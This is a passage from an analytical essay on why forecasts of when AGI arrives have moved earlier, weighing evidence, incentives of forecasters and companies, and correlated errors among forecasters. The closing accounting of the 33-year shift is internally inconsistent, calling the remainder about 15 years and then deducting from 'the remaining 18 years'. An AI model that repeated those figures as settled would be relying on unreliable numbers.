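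Experience probably explains part of the gap. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Few other people have seen AI used this way. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and one poll can't separate what employees learned there from what they believed when they arrived. Asking new employees on their first day and again a year later would help.

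### Skeptics have incentives as well

LeCun's company depends on his view that language models won't lead to real intelligence. If they do, much of the money he raised will have gone to the wrong technology. Amodei has the same kind of conflict of interest. Both men seem to have held their beliefs before they started their companies. In October 2024, while still at Meta, LeCun said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer.

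Academics who have publicly argued for slow progress would have to admit a mistake if they shortened their timelines. Researchers may also like to think that their own work is unusually hard to automate. Respondents to the 2023 survey most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last that would be automated, shortly before AI became very good at both.

Long forecasts are also safer for a forecaster's reputation, because someone who predicts AGI in 2060 may never have to face the result, while an error about 2027 will soon be obvious. The people around Cotra pushed her toward earlier dates, but her own past forecast held her back. The direction of the pressure therefore depends on the forecaster's colleagues.

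### When twenty forecasters count as two

A forecaster who learns that twenty well-informed people have shortened their timelines has a reason to do the same. But if the twenty reached their dates partly by reading each other, they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The effect is easy to calculate. If every pair among *n* forecasters has errors with correlation *ρ*, the average of their forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

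*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as four independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and increasing their number to a thousand hardly changes that.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is probably high. Cotra works at METR, and Davidson and the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, which runs the yearly forecasting survey. In April, the AI Futures Project wrote that the short timelines of company researchers it respected counted "for something". The maker of the chart of named forecasters took other people's revisions as a sign that it was time to revise again.

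Lifland thinks his median forecast moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024 at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. That change accounts for three of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025.

Forecasters can also influence each other through arguments, sometimes toward later dates. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him. Forecasters should change their minds when an argument convinces them, but a flaw in this one would affect both Kokotajlo's forecast and Lifland's.

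Sarma and colleagues think the shift to earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models, which they call independent. They also warn that forecasters and companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to errors in the same direction. This warning seems more important, because the people using these different methods read the same METR chart. Even the RAND review is partly tied to the companies, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, though it did receive comments from Narayanan as well as Cotra and Kokotajlo.

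Imitation can't explain all of the revision. In August, the three authors at the AI Futures Project used the same model, but their medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. The thousands of researchers in the 2023 survey were also too many and too scattered to be copying a few forecasters, although they had all heard of ChatGPT.

### How much of the 33 years is left

These causes overlap, so dividing the revision between them is partly a guess. The two dates at the start are 33 years apart, but the gap is only 13 years when comparing researchers' answers to the same question in 2022 and 2023. Later evidence explains some of the other 20 years. Between January 2024 and November 2026, Lifland's median for top-expert AI fell by roughly ten years and Kokotajlo's hardly changed, so five years is a reasonable middle figure for the effect of that evidence.

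The remaining 15 years or so, a little under half the total, come from changes in who is forecasting and what they forecast. The easier milestone probably accounts for one to three of these years, judging by forecasters who gave dates for several milestones. The rest come from comparing a broad group of researchers with a small group that already expected AGI much sooner.

Incentives and imitation may also have affected the remaining 18 years. By Lifland's account, his companions' influence explains no more than about a tenth of his revision, but people don't notice everything that influences them, so a quarter is a safer estimate. Deducting that from the 18 years would leave about 13 or 14 years, or 40% of the original gap, as a response to evidence about AI. The true share could easily be as low as a quarter or as high as two-thirds.

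The share of the revision that comes from evidence also varies between people. Evidence seems to account for most of Lifland's revision and probably most of Erdil's, although Erdil has since joined an AI company. Kokotajlo has hardly revised his date since 2022.
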